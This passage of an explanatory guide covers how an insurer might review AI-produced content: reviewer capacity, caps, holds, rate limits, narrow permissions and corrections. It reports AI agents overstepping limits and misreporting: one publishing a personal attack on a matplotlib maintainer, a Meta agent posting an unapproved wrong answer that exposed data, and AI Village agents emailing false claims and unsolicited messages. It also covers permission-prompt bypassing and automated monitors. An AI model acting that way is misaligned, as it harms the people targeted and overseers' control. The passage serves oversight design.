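Hiring a fourth reviewer would postpone the insurer's overload from the fourth month to the tenth, and hiring a fifth would postpone it to the fifteenth. Each new reviewer adds the same 1,200 minutes but delays the overload by less than the one before, because the load grows by more minutes each month. Halving the growth rate to 2.5% would postpone the overload to the eighth month with the current three reviewers.

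Naito proves a general version of this. If the load grows by a constant percentage and capacity grows by a constant amount, the load always overtakes capacity eventually. With fixed capacity, the time this takes is

*t* = ln(*C* / *W*) / ln(1 + *g*)

where *W* is the present load and *g* its growth rate. For the insurer's two highest tiers, *t* is 3.7 months. Extra capacity appears only inside a logarithm, so at 30% growth a year, even doubling the number of reviewers gains just 2.6 years.

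Naito also simulated what would happen if an institution limited the number of submissions per person and made long or complicated ones more costly to submit. In the median run, this postponed overload by three years compared with only hiring and training reviewers. The result depends heavily on the ranges Naito assumed. When the deterrent to complicated submissions was weak and wore off within five years, the scheme was more often worse than better compared with only hiring and training. The limit on the number of submissions was more robust than the deterrent.

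The number of articles an insurer produces may stop growing by itself. Growth of 5% a month comes to about 80% a year, and an insurer with the same number of customers has no obvious need for 80% more articles. Employees may be writing the extra ones simply because AI has made it easy.

### Producing fewer items

*Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a reporter who writes more than 50 stories a day for the news site Quartz with AI assistance. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story, including any checks. At the insurer's rate of 20 minutes per article, reviewing 50 stories would take nearly 17 hours.

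A newsroom in Cleveland set up an "AI rewrite desk" without increasing its output. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have saved enough time for an extra day of reporting in the field. Atassi has an interest in the experiment's success, but keeping output steady doesn't add to editors' load, and reporters who have spent longer in the field should know more about what they hand in.

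If the insurer published 60 articles and marketing claims a week instead of 90, it would free 600 minutes of review time. The marketing team would have to decide which 30 to drop, and would probably start with the ones few people read.

### Using pre-approved templates

Many customer messages differ only in a name, a date or an amount. Software could fill these in, as the insurer's template already does for deadlines, so that a specialist and the general counsel would need to approve the fixed text only once. If 15 templates covered half of the 300 customer messages, reviewing the templates at two hours each would take 1,800 minutes, or half a week of the three reviewers' time. Using them would then remove 900 minutes from the full review load every week.

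If the number of routine messages doubled, the templates would still need no further review until the policy changed, so they handle growth better than an extra reviewer would. But an error in a template reaches everyone who gets that message, so the insurer should spend two hours reviewing each one rather than six minutes. Software or an employee can also choose the wrong template, so a specialist should still check a sample of messages.

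With these templates and 30 fewer articles, the insurer could go back to reviewing every other customer message without hiring anyone:

| Review work | Minutes a week |
|---|---|
| 10 regulated or legal documents | 1,200 |
| 60 articles and marketing claims | 1,200 |
| 150 customer messages written individually | 900 |
| Sample of 30 messages from templates | 180 |
| Sample of 60 internal notes | 120 |
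| Total | 3,600 |

This leaves no spare time for illness or an unusually complicated document, so the insurer would be wise to cut a little further.

### Capping what each reviewer gets

A cap can keep reviewers' workload from growing again. The Indian news site Scroll set one because AI-assisted work was tiring its reviewers. Sannuta Raghu, its head of AI product, told the Reuters Institute that staff now go "with this fine-tooth comb" over work they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. The Reuters Institute doesn't say what Scroll's limit is or give evidence on whether reviewers have caught more errors since.

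The insurer can calculate its cap from the available review time. If it sets aside 1,200 minutes a week for tier 3, the marketing team can submit 60 items. A 61st has to wait until the next week or replace one of the others. The marketing team therefore has to decide which items matter most. Without a cap, the reviewers would have to make that decision by reading some items less carefully.

People may respond to a limit on the number of items by making each item longer. Naito cites a similar response at the European Patent Office, which introduced fees in 2008 for extra claims (the parts of a patent that define what it protects). Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The insurer could therefore cap factual statements instead of articles, since a specialist takes about a minute to check each statement. A weekly limit of 1,200 statements would allow 60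 articles of the usual length or 30 that are twice as long.

### When an agent sends or publishes

With an AI agent, the timing of review matters as much as the reviewers' total workload. Review can prevent harm only if it finishes before the harm occurs or while someone can still undo the release.

If a letter gives the wrong deadline to a customer whose pipe burst yesterday, a second letter would still arrive in time to correct it. An agent's mistake in a live conversation can do harm much sooner. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that the policy covers a flooded cellar, the customer may hire a pumping company within the hour. A specialist who reads the reply the next morning would then be too late to prevent the expense.

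In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, who had rejected its code. The maintainer's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), quotes the agent's anonymous operator, who did not read the post before it went online. The operator had told the agent to blog often, to follow its work without getting messages from it. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

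The operator was therefore supervising the agent by reading a public website, where anyone else could see each post as soon as the operator could. Saving the posts as private drafts would have given the operator the same information. The operator had restricted the agent by running it on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, but this protected only the operator's personal data.

The agent may not have acted alone. The maintainer estimates a 75% chance that the operator neither directed nor approved the post, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

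An unreviewed message can also do harm inside a company. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reports that a Meta engineer used an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. According to Techzine, the answer was wrong and the colleague followed it, which exposed company and user data to employees not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data. Deleting the post would not have reversed the exposure, because the colleague had already acted on the answer.

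### Three hundred emails

AI Village is a project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and internet access. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which the agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements. For example, Heifer International declined to use a tool the agents had built to screen people's eligibility for benefits, but the agents later told other organisations by email that Heifer had "validated" the tool and was using it around the world.

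Only a few dozen of the emails reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

When the agents promoted a puzzle game, most of their emails were accurate at first, and false claims appeared only after about five to ten messages. An organisation that reviewed only the first few emails before letting the agents work alone could have missed these claims, so reviewers should keep sampling for as long as an agent is sending messages.

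In December 2025, AI Village asked its agents to do random acts of kindness. They interpreted this as "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers", in the project's words, quoted by the Linux news site It's FOSS. The agents were using the ordinary Gmail website, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Several of the programmers who received the emails complained, and the project has since instructed its agents not to send unsolicited email, according to Tekofsky. Like the written instructions that ISACA warns against, this is a weak control, because the agents can still open a mail program and press send.

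### Approving one request after another

An organisation can make an agent ask permission before each action. The best figures on how people respond come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

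A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. But they knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful.

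An automatic check by another AI model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers stopped six of the 116 it let through, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands only to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The planted commands were easy to recognise as dangerous, and the check did less well on subtler cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

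Constant requests also lead people to turn them off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests disabled. An organisation that relies on this control should check that it is still on.

Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often. Either way, the insurer's specialists would probably do more good by approving how the agent will answer questions about flooded cellars, with the policy wording beside the proposed answer, than by clicking "approve" on 60 replies a day. They would still need to check a sample of replies, because an agent can depart from a plan.

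### Holds, staged release, rate limits and narrow permissions

The insurer has four main ways to keep an agent from releasing content faster than people can deal with its mistakes.

| Control | How it works | Reviewer time | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Nothing goes out until a person approves it. | Full review of each item | Errors that the reviewer misses |
| Staged release | A small group receives the item first. | Some time after the first stage | Errors that nobody in the group reports |
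| Rate limit | The agent can send only so many items an hour. | Regular checks on what it has sent | A single harmful message |
| Narrow permissions | The agent has no means of taking certain actions. | None for each item | Errors in whatever it can still do |

A *hold* would have kept both the attack on the maintainer and the answer on Meta's forum from going out until a person had read them. A hold takes the most reviewer time, so the insurer should use it where an error would be hard to undo.

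*Staged release* suits a mailing to many people. Suppose the insurer has 40,000 policyholders and sends the water-damage letter to 400 of them first. If the deadline is wrong, the letter misleads 400 people instead of 40,000, provided someone reports the error before the second stage. If one recipient in 500 would notice and report it, the chance that at least one of the 400 does so is only 55%. The insurer would need to start with about 1,500 people to raise the chance to 95%. Customers are unlikely to notice a wrong deadline because few know the right one. Staged release works better for errors they would notice much sooner, such as a broken link or a wrong name.

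A *rate limit* restricts how much an agent can send before someone steps in. The insurer's 300 customer messages a week come to fewer than eight an hour. If the insurer limits the agent to 15 an hour and a specialist checks sent messages every four hours, at most 60 can go out between checks, even if a fault makes the agent try to send thousands. But the limit doesn't stop a single harmful message, such as the attack on the maintainer. Many rate limits would also have allowed the emails from AI Village's agents, which attempted only about 20 a day on average.

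*Narrow permissions* take no reviewer time once they are in place. If the insurer's agent has no password for the website, it can't publish there, even by mistake or when instructed to. The Meta engineer wanted an analysis, so the agent needed to read the forum but not to post on it.

Claude Code's automatic check bases permissions partly on what people can undo. Anthropic explains that the agent can edit files inside a project without the check because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes later. The check's default rules block the agent from sending out internal data or permanently deleting work.

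The insurer could let its agent save drafts freely and send template messages under a rate limit. Replies about what a policy covers would still wait for a specialist, and the table of review work includes time for them under the 150 individual messages. The hold should not expire automatically. If software sent each reply after an hour without a decision, the number of unreviewed replies would be highest when specialists were busiest, such as after a storm.

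## Correcting a failure and choosing what to repair first

A hold stops only the errors that the specialist notices, so an error will still go out occasionally. Suppose the water-damage letter has reached all 40,000 of the insurer's policyholders and gives them 30 days to report a leak instead of 60. (These figures are again illustrative.) The insurer has to deal with the letter before it decides which controls to repair, and it probably can't repair them all at once.

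### Five steps after a bad release

To stop further release, the insurer cancels any copies and reminders still waiting in the mailing system. If the AI agent uses the letter as a source, the insurer also has to remove it from the agent's sources, or the agent will go on telling customers that they have 30 days. Whoever spots the error should be able to do this without first establishing whose fault it was. They should also save the letter and its records before anyone edits them.

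A correction is enough if the insurer knows what is wrong with the item and has checked the rest of it. If the insurer can't yet tell how much is wrong, withdrawing the whole item is safer. A posted letter can't be withdrawn, so the insurer has to send a replacement.

*An organisation should tell the people who relied on the faulty content.* The insurer can't identify the customers who gave up on day 45, so it has to write to all 40,000. The second letter should admit that the first was wrong, give the right deadline and invite late claims. If the insurer just sent a new leaflet with the right number, a customer who had given up would have no reason to think again.

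*Search for similar items.* The same prompt, AI tool or outdated source may have spoiled other letters.

*Finding the cause.* The insurer needs to know how the error got into the letter and why nobody caught it. An organisation can easily answer one of these questions and forget the other.

The US National Academies, which advise on science, engineering and medicine, took several of these steps in November 2026 with a report about correcting the scientific record. They paused its release because some references gave authors' first names wrongly, according to their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026). They rechecked every citation, found that the publications were real and relevant, and released the report five days late. Staff had verified the citations earlier in the year but then added more references after peer review, and nobody did a final check. The statement does not explain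 where the wrong names came from. An AI-detection tool flagged nothing in the text.

### A correction that kept the error

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, which began as a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, a Delaware court fined a lawyer for an unverified brief but spared the firm. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) describes what happened after the plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January 2026.

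Five days later, the defendants pointed out that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted that he had used AI to revise it and had not verified the citations. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version.

The correction removed the quotation marks around the invented statements of law but left the statements in the brief. For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries (people such as company directors, who must act in others' interests) almost always have financial stakes aligned with those of the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain this idea.

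Removing the quotation marks turned a false quotation into a false paraphrase, much as the junior solicitor did in *Cork v Smith*. To correct the sentence, Rollo needed to read *Perconti*, then either find a decision that supported the claim or delete the claim. The judge later ordered him to explain why he had kept the false propositions and to say whether he had read the decisions himself before filing the correction.

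The defendants objected to the corrected brief and reported similar problems in another of the plaintiffs' filings. Rollo replied that they should have raised the errors with him before going to the court, and insisted that the authorities he cited were real and supported his arguments. The judge answered that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the case ended in November and that Rollo, who had by then accepted full responsibility, had to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used a tool he was piloting there. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and he filed the brief without rechecking their work. The plaintiffs had won the fee dispute in February, so the errors didn't lose them that ruling.

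Other lawyers have botched corrections too. In a May 2026 sanctions order quoted by Folsom, a federal judge checked both a lawyer's filing and the notice correcting it. Several cases still didn't support the claims made for them, and some quotations were not in the sources. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which the opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. The lawyer's reply brief acknowledged "a serious error" but cited more invented cases, and the appeal papers ended up with 23 fake citations.

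People usually write corrections in a hurry, and they tend to fix only the points someone complained about. The insurer should treat a correction as a new item in at least the same tier as the original, and someone new should review the whole text.

A correction also has to be prompt and honest about the cause. *Fessing Up* (Washington State Bar News, 2025) discusses the ethics rule that requires lawyers to correct false statements of law they have made to a court, and warns that delay is risky. Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026), a US district judge, declined to sanction a lawyer over AI-drafted arguments because the lawyer gave an explanation and appreciated how serious the matter was. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that the errors came from a draft filed by mistake, and did not mention AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that the prosecutor had intentionally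 violated the duty of candour.

### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy and gave the public two months to comment. On 24 April an outside organisation wrote to communications minister Solly Malatsi about problems with the draft, and the news site News24 then reported that it contained fictitious references. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April because it cited sources that did not exist, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious.

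Because the department withdrew the whole draft, the public will wait about a year for a second chance to comment. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the new version is due before the cabinet by March 2027, and that the public can comment only after that. According to Dludla, Malatsi said that much of the policy's content had not faced significant challenge, so the department might have replaced the bad references and extended the deadline instead. But withdrawal was probably right, because the department did not yet know how the references had got into the draft, and readers could not tell which of the policy's claims had real support.

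South Africa's Home Affairs department made a narrower correction within days. It had found apparent hallucinations in the reference list of a white paper on citizenship and immigration. News24 counted 102 bad references out of 148, according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucinations* (2026). The department still withdrew only the list and kept the text as government policy. It explains in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* that the text doesn't cite the references, which staff seem to have attached afterwards.

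The number of bad references matters less than how much of the text relies on them, so a department with 102 bad references can reasonably withdraw less than one with six. But Home Affairs said the text was unaffected before its independent investigation was complete, and readers now have no list of sources to check.

Home Affairs also appointed a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. An organisation that hasn't recorded where it used AI has little choice but to search this widely, whereas one with good records could start with the documents that AI helped to write.

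When the communications department looked for the cause, two suspended officials admitted using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. The department's director-general also pointed to a translated document from Chile as the source of the references, but did not confirm this. Neither account explains why nobody noticed the references before publication. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, quotes Malatsi as saying that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft. That feedback evidently did not cover the sources. The headline of Whitehead (2026) gives the minister's explanation, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

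Malatsi told Parliament that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". Suspending two officials addresses only the people challenge. To fix the system, the department has to have someone open every reference before the cabinet sees the next draft, whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

### Ranking repairs by the loss they avoid

Suppose the insurer's own investigation leaves it with four possible repairs, none of which it has made yet. It can rank them by the expected loss that each avoids for every pound it costs:

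*R* = (*f* × *s* × *h*) / *c*

*f* is the number of failures a week, *s* is the share of them that the repair would stop, *h* is the average loss from each failure, and *c* is what the repair costs a week.

The insurer's agent sends five wrong replies a week about what policies cover, and each costs £200 on average. If replies were held until specialists had read them, the specialists would catch 60% of the wrong ones, or three a week, and avoid a loss of £600. The insurer has already set aside time for this reading, so the hold would add only £100 a week for managing the queue.

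*A named approver for tier 4.* Once every 25 weeks, a legal or regulatory document with a serious fault goes out without approval from anyone who has the authority to refuse it. The average loss is £60,000. An approver would stop half of these documents, which would save £1,200 a week and cost £300 in working time.

Once a quarter, the insurer has to find every article affected by a faulty prompt. Without an audit trail, its reviewers have to reread 12 weeks of tier 3 content, which takes 360 hours. An audit trail would let them read only the 60 items that came from that prompt, which would take 20 hours. At £50 an hour, the 340 hours saved are worth £17,000 a quarter, or about £1,300 a week. Keeping the audit trail costs £200 a week.

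Spending ten more minutes fact-checking each of the 90 tier 3 items would take 15 hours and cost £750. It would stop half of the 1.8 wrong items that now get past the specialists each week. At £500 per error, preventing those 0.9 errors would save £450.

| Repair | Loss avoided a week | Cost a week | Loss avoided per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | £1,300 | £200 | £6.50 |
| Hold on automated messages | £600 | £100 | £6.00 |
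| Named approver for tier 4 | £1,200 | £300 | £4.00 |
| Deeper fact-checking of tier 3 | £450 | £750 | £0.60 |

On these figures, deeper fact-checking costs more than it saves. But if each error cost £5,000 instead of £500, fact-checking would avoid £4,500 in losses a week, or £6.00 for each pound spent. It would tie with the hold for second place and bring a larger weekly gain than the other three repairs combined. Fact-checking breaks even when an error costs about £830, and it would rank first if an error cost more than about £5,400.

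The insurer therefore has to decide whose losses to count. The £500 might cover only its own expenses, such as handling a complaint and publishing a correction. If the error also makes a customer give up a valid claim worth £4,500, the total loss is £5,000. The insurer's accounts would never show the customer's loss, because the company saves that money, so managers who look only at the accounts would underrate the errors that hurt customers most.

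Averages are also hard to estimate when a few errors cause most of the loss. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost £50 each and the other costs £45,050, which gives an average of £500. In ten weeks the insurer would see about nine of the errors that deeper checking could have stopped. There is a 91% chance that all nine would be £50 errors, in which case the insurer would estimate the average at £50. Its estimate should include at least one costly error that hasn't happened yet.

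Buying repairs in order of the ratio doesn't always make the best use of a fixed budget. With £500 a week, the insurer would choose the audit trail and the hold, which together cost £300 and avoid £1,900. The remaining £200 wouldn't cover another repair. The audit trail and the approver together cost exactly £500 and avoid £2,500.

Repairs can also affect each other's value. If better fact-checking halved the number of searches, the audit trail would save £650 a week, or £3.25 per pound spent, and drop below the approver in the ranking. The insurer should recalculate the ranking after each repair.

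### Whether to repair governance or content first

The top three repairs in the table all concern governance. The table's figures are invented, but there are also general reasons to start with governance. A faulty release step affects every current and future item that passes through it, while correcting the burst-pipe article leaves the other 89 items that week unchanged. Governance failures can also go unnoticed for a long time, as with the insurer's correct but unapproved notice. Without an audit trail, the insurer can't tell how often its content is wrong, so it can hardly estimate the value of a content repair.

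On the other hand, the harm to people comes from the content. If a customer loses a valid claim because of a wrong deadline, a complete record of who approved the deadline won't get the money back. Governance repairs can also protect the organisation more than its audience. Richards, Layton & Finger, the firm in *Leiske*, had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training. The judge treated these safeguards as grounds for sparing the firm, but they had not kept the false propositions out of the brief.

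An organisation should repair its governance first if staff or software bypass a process that would have worked, or if nobody knows whether they do. If an error would have gone out even with everyone following the process, as with the double-counted claims in the insurer's report, it should start with the content. A charity that publishes two articles a month and has one approver will also gain more from checking the articles' facts properly than from a new approval system.

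In most cases, though, an organisation should start wherever software can release something irreversible that nobody has reviewed. Sampling, complaints and corrections all rely on having time to repair the damage, and an irreversible release leaves none. A hold gives reviewers a chance to find a content error and the approver a chance to refuse, so it helps with both kinds of fault. It is also quick to introduce and easy to remove if it proves unnecessary, so it is a fairly safe choice when the insurer's estimates are poor. Even if specialists caught only a third of the agent's wrong replies, as the physicians did in the experiment, the hold would still avoid £3.30 in losses for every pound spent.

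The main exception is when waiting does harm. The £100 excludes what the delay costs customers. If the hold applies to 150 replies a week and waiting costs each customer more than about £3.30, the hold does more harm than good. A customer with water coming through the ceiling may lose far more than that in an hour. For such messages, the insurer could let the agent send a fixed, pre-approved instruction to turn off the stopcock, and hold only the answer about cover.

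### Measures to track and how they mislead

After making a repair, the insurer needs to check whether it works. Every obvious measure can improve for a bad reason, so the insurer should compare each one with a second measure.

| Measure | How it can mislead | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that customers report | Customers may not know the right deadline, or may give up without complaining. | Errors found in a random sample of released items |
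| Errors that reviewers find | The number falls when drafts improve and also when reviewers tire. | Share of planted errors that reviewers find |
| Share of items with an approval | It can reach 100% if approvers click without reading. | Refusals, and the reasons given for them |
| Time from report to correction | A fast correction may leave the false claim in place, as in *Leiske*. | Share of corrections that a second reviewer finds complete |
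| Number of people told about an error | Many may not open the letter. | Refused claims reopened and late claims received |
| Repeat errors from a known cause | Investigators can record the same cause under a new name. | A yearly rereading of all incident reports by an outsider |

Some figures may get worse after a good repair. An audit trail will probably raise the number of known governance failures at first, because the insurer can now see failures it used to miss. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count would have a reason to oppose the audit trail or to classify incidents as something else.

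Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If an average of 1.8 wrong articles go out each week, the insurer can expect about seven in four weeks. Even if nothing has changed, there is a 16% chance of four or fewer. A manager who introduced deeper fact-checking at the start of those four weeks could easily credit it with the drop. The insurer should wait several months before judging a repair that deals with so few errors, and should set the date for doing so in advance.

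Software scores need particular care because they depend on settings that someone has to choose. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of civil complaints filed in four county courts in California and Oklahoma. In one sample, changing a single threshold in an AI detector raised the share flagged as AI-written from about 10% to about 98%. An insurer that tracked "AI-written items" this way could report almost any figure, and none would measure how many items were wrong.
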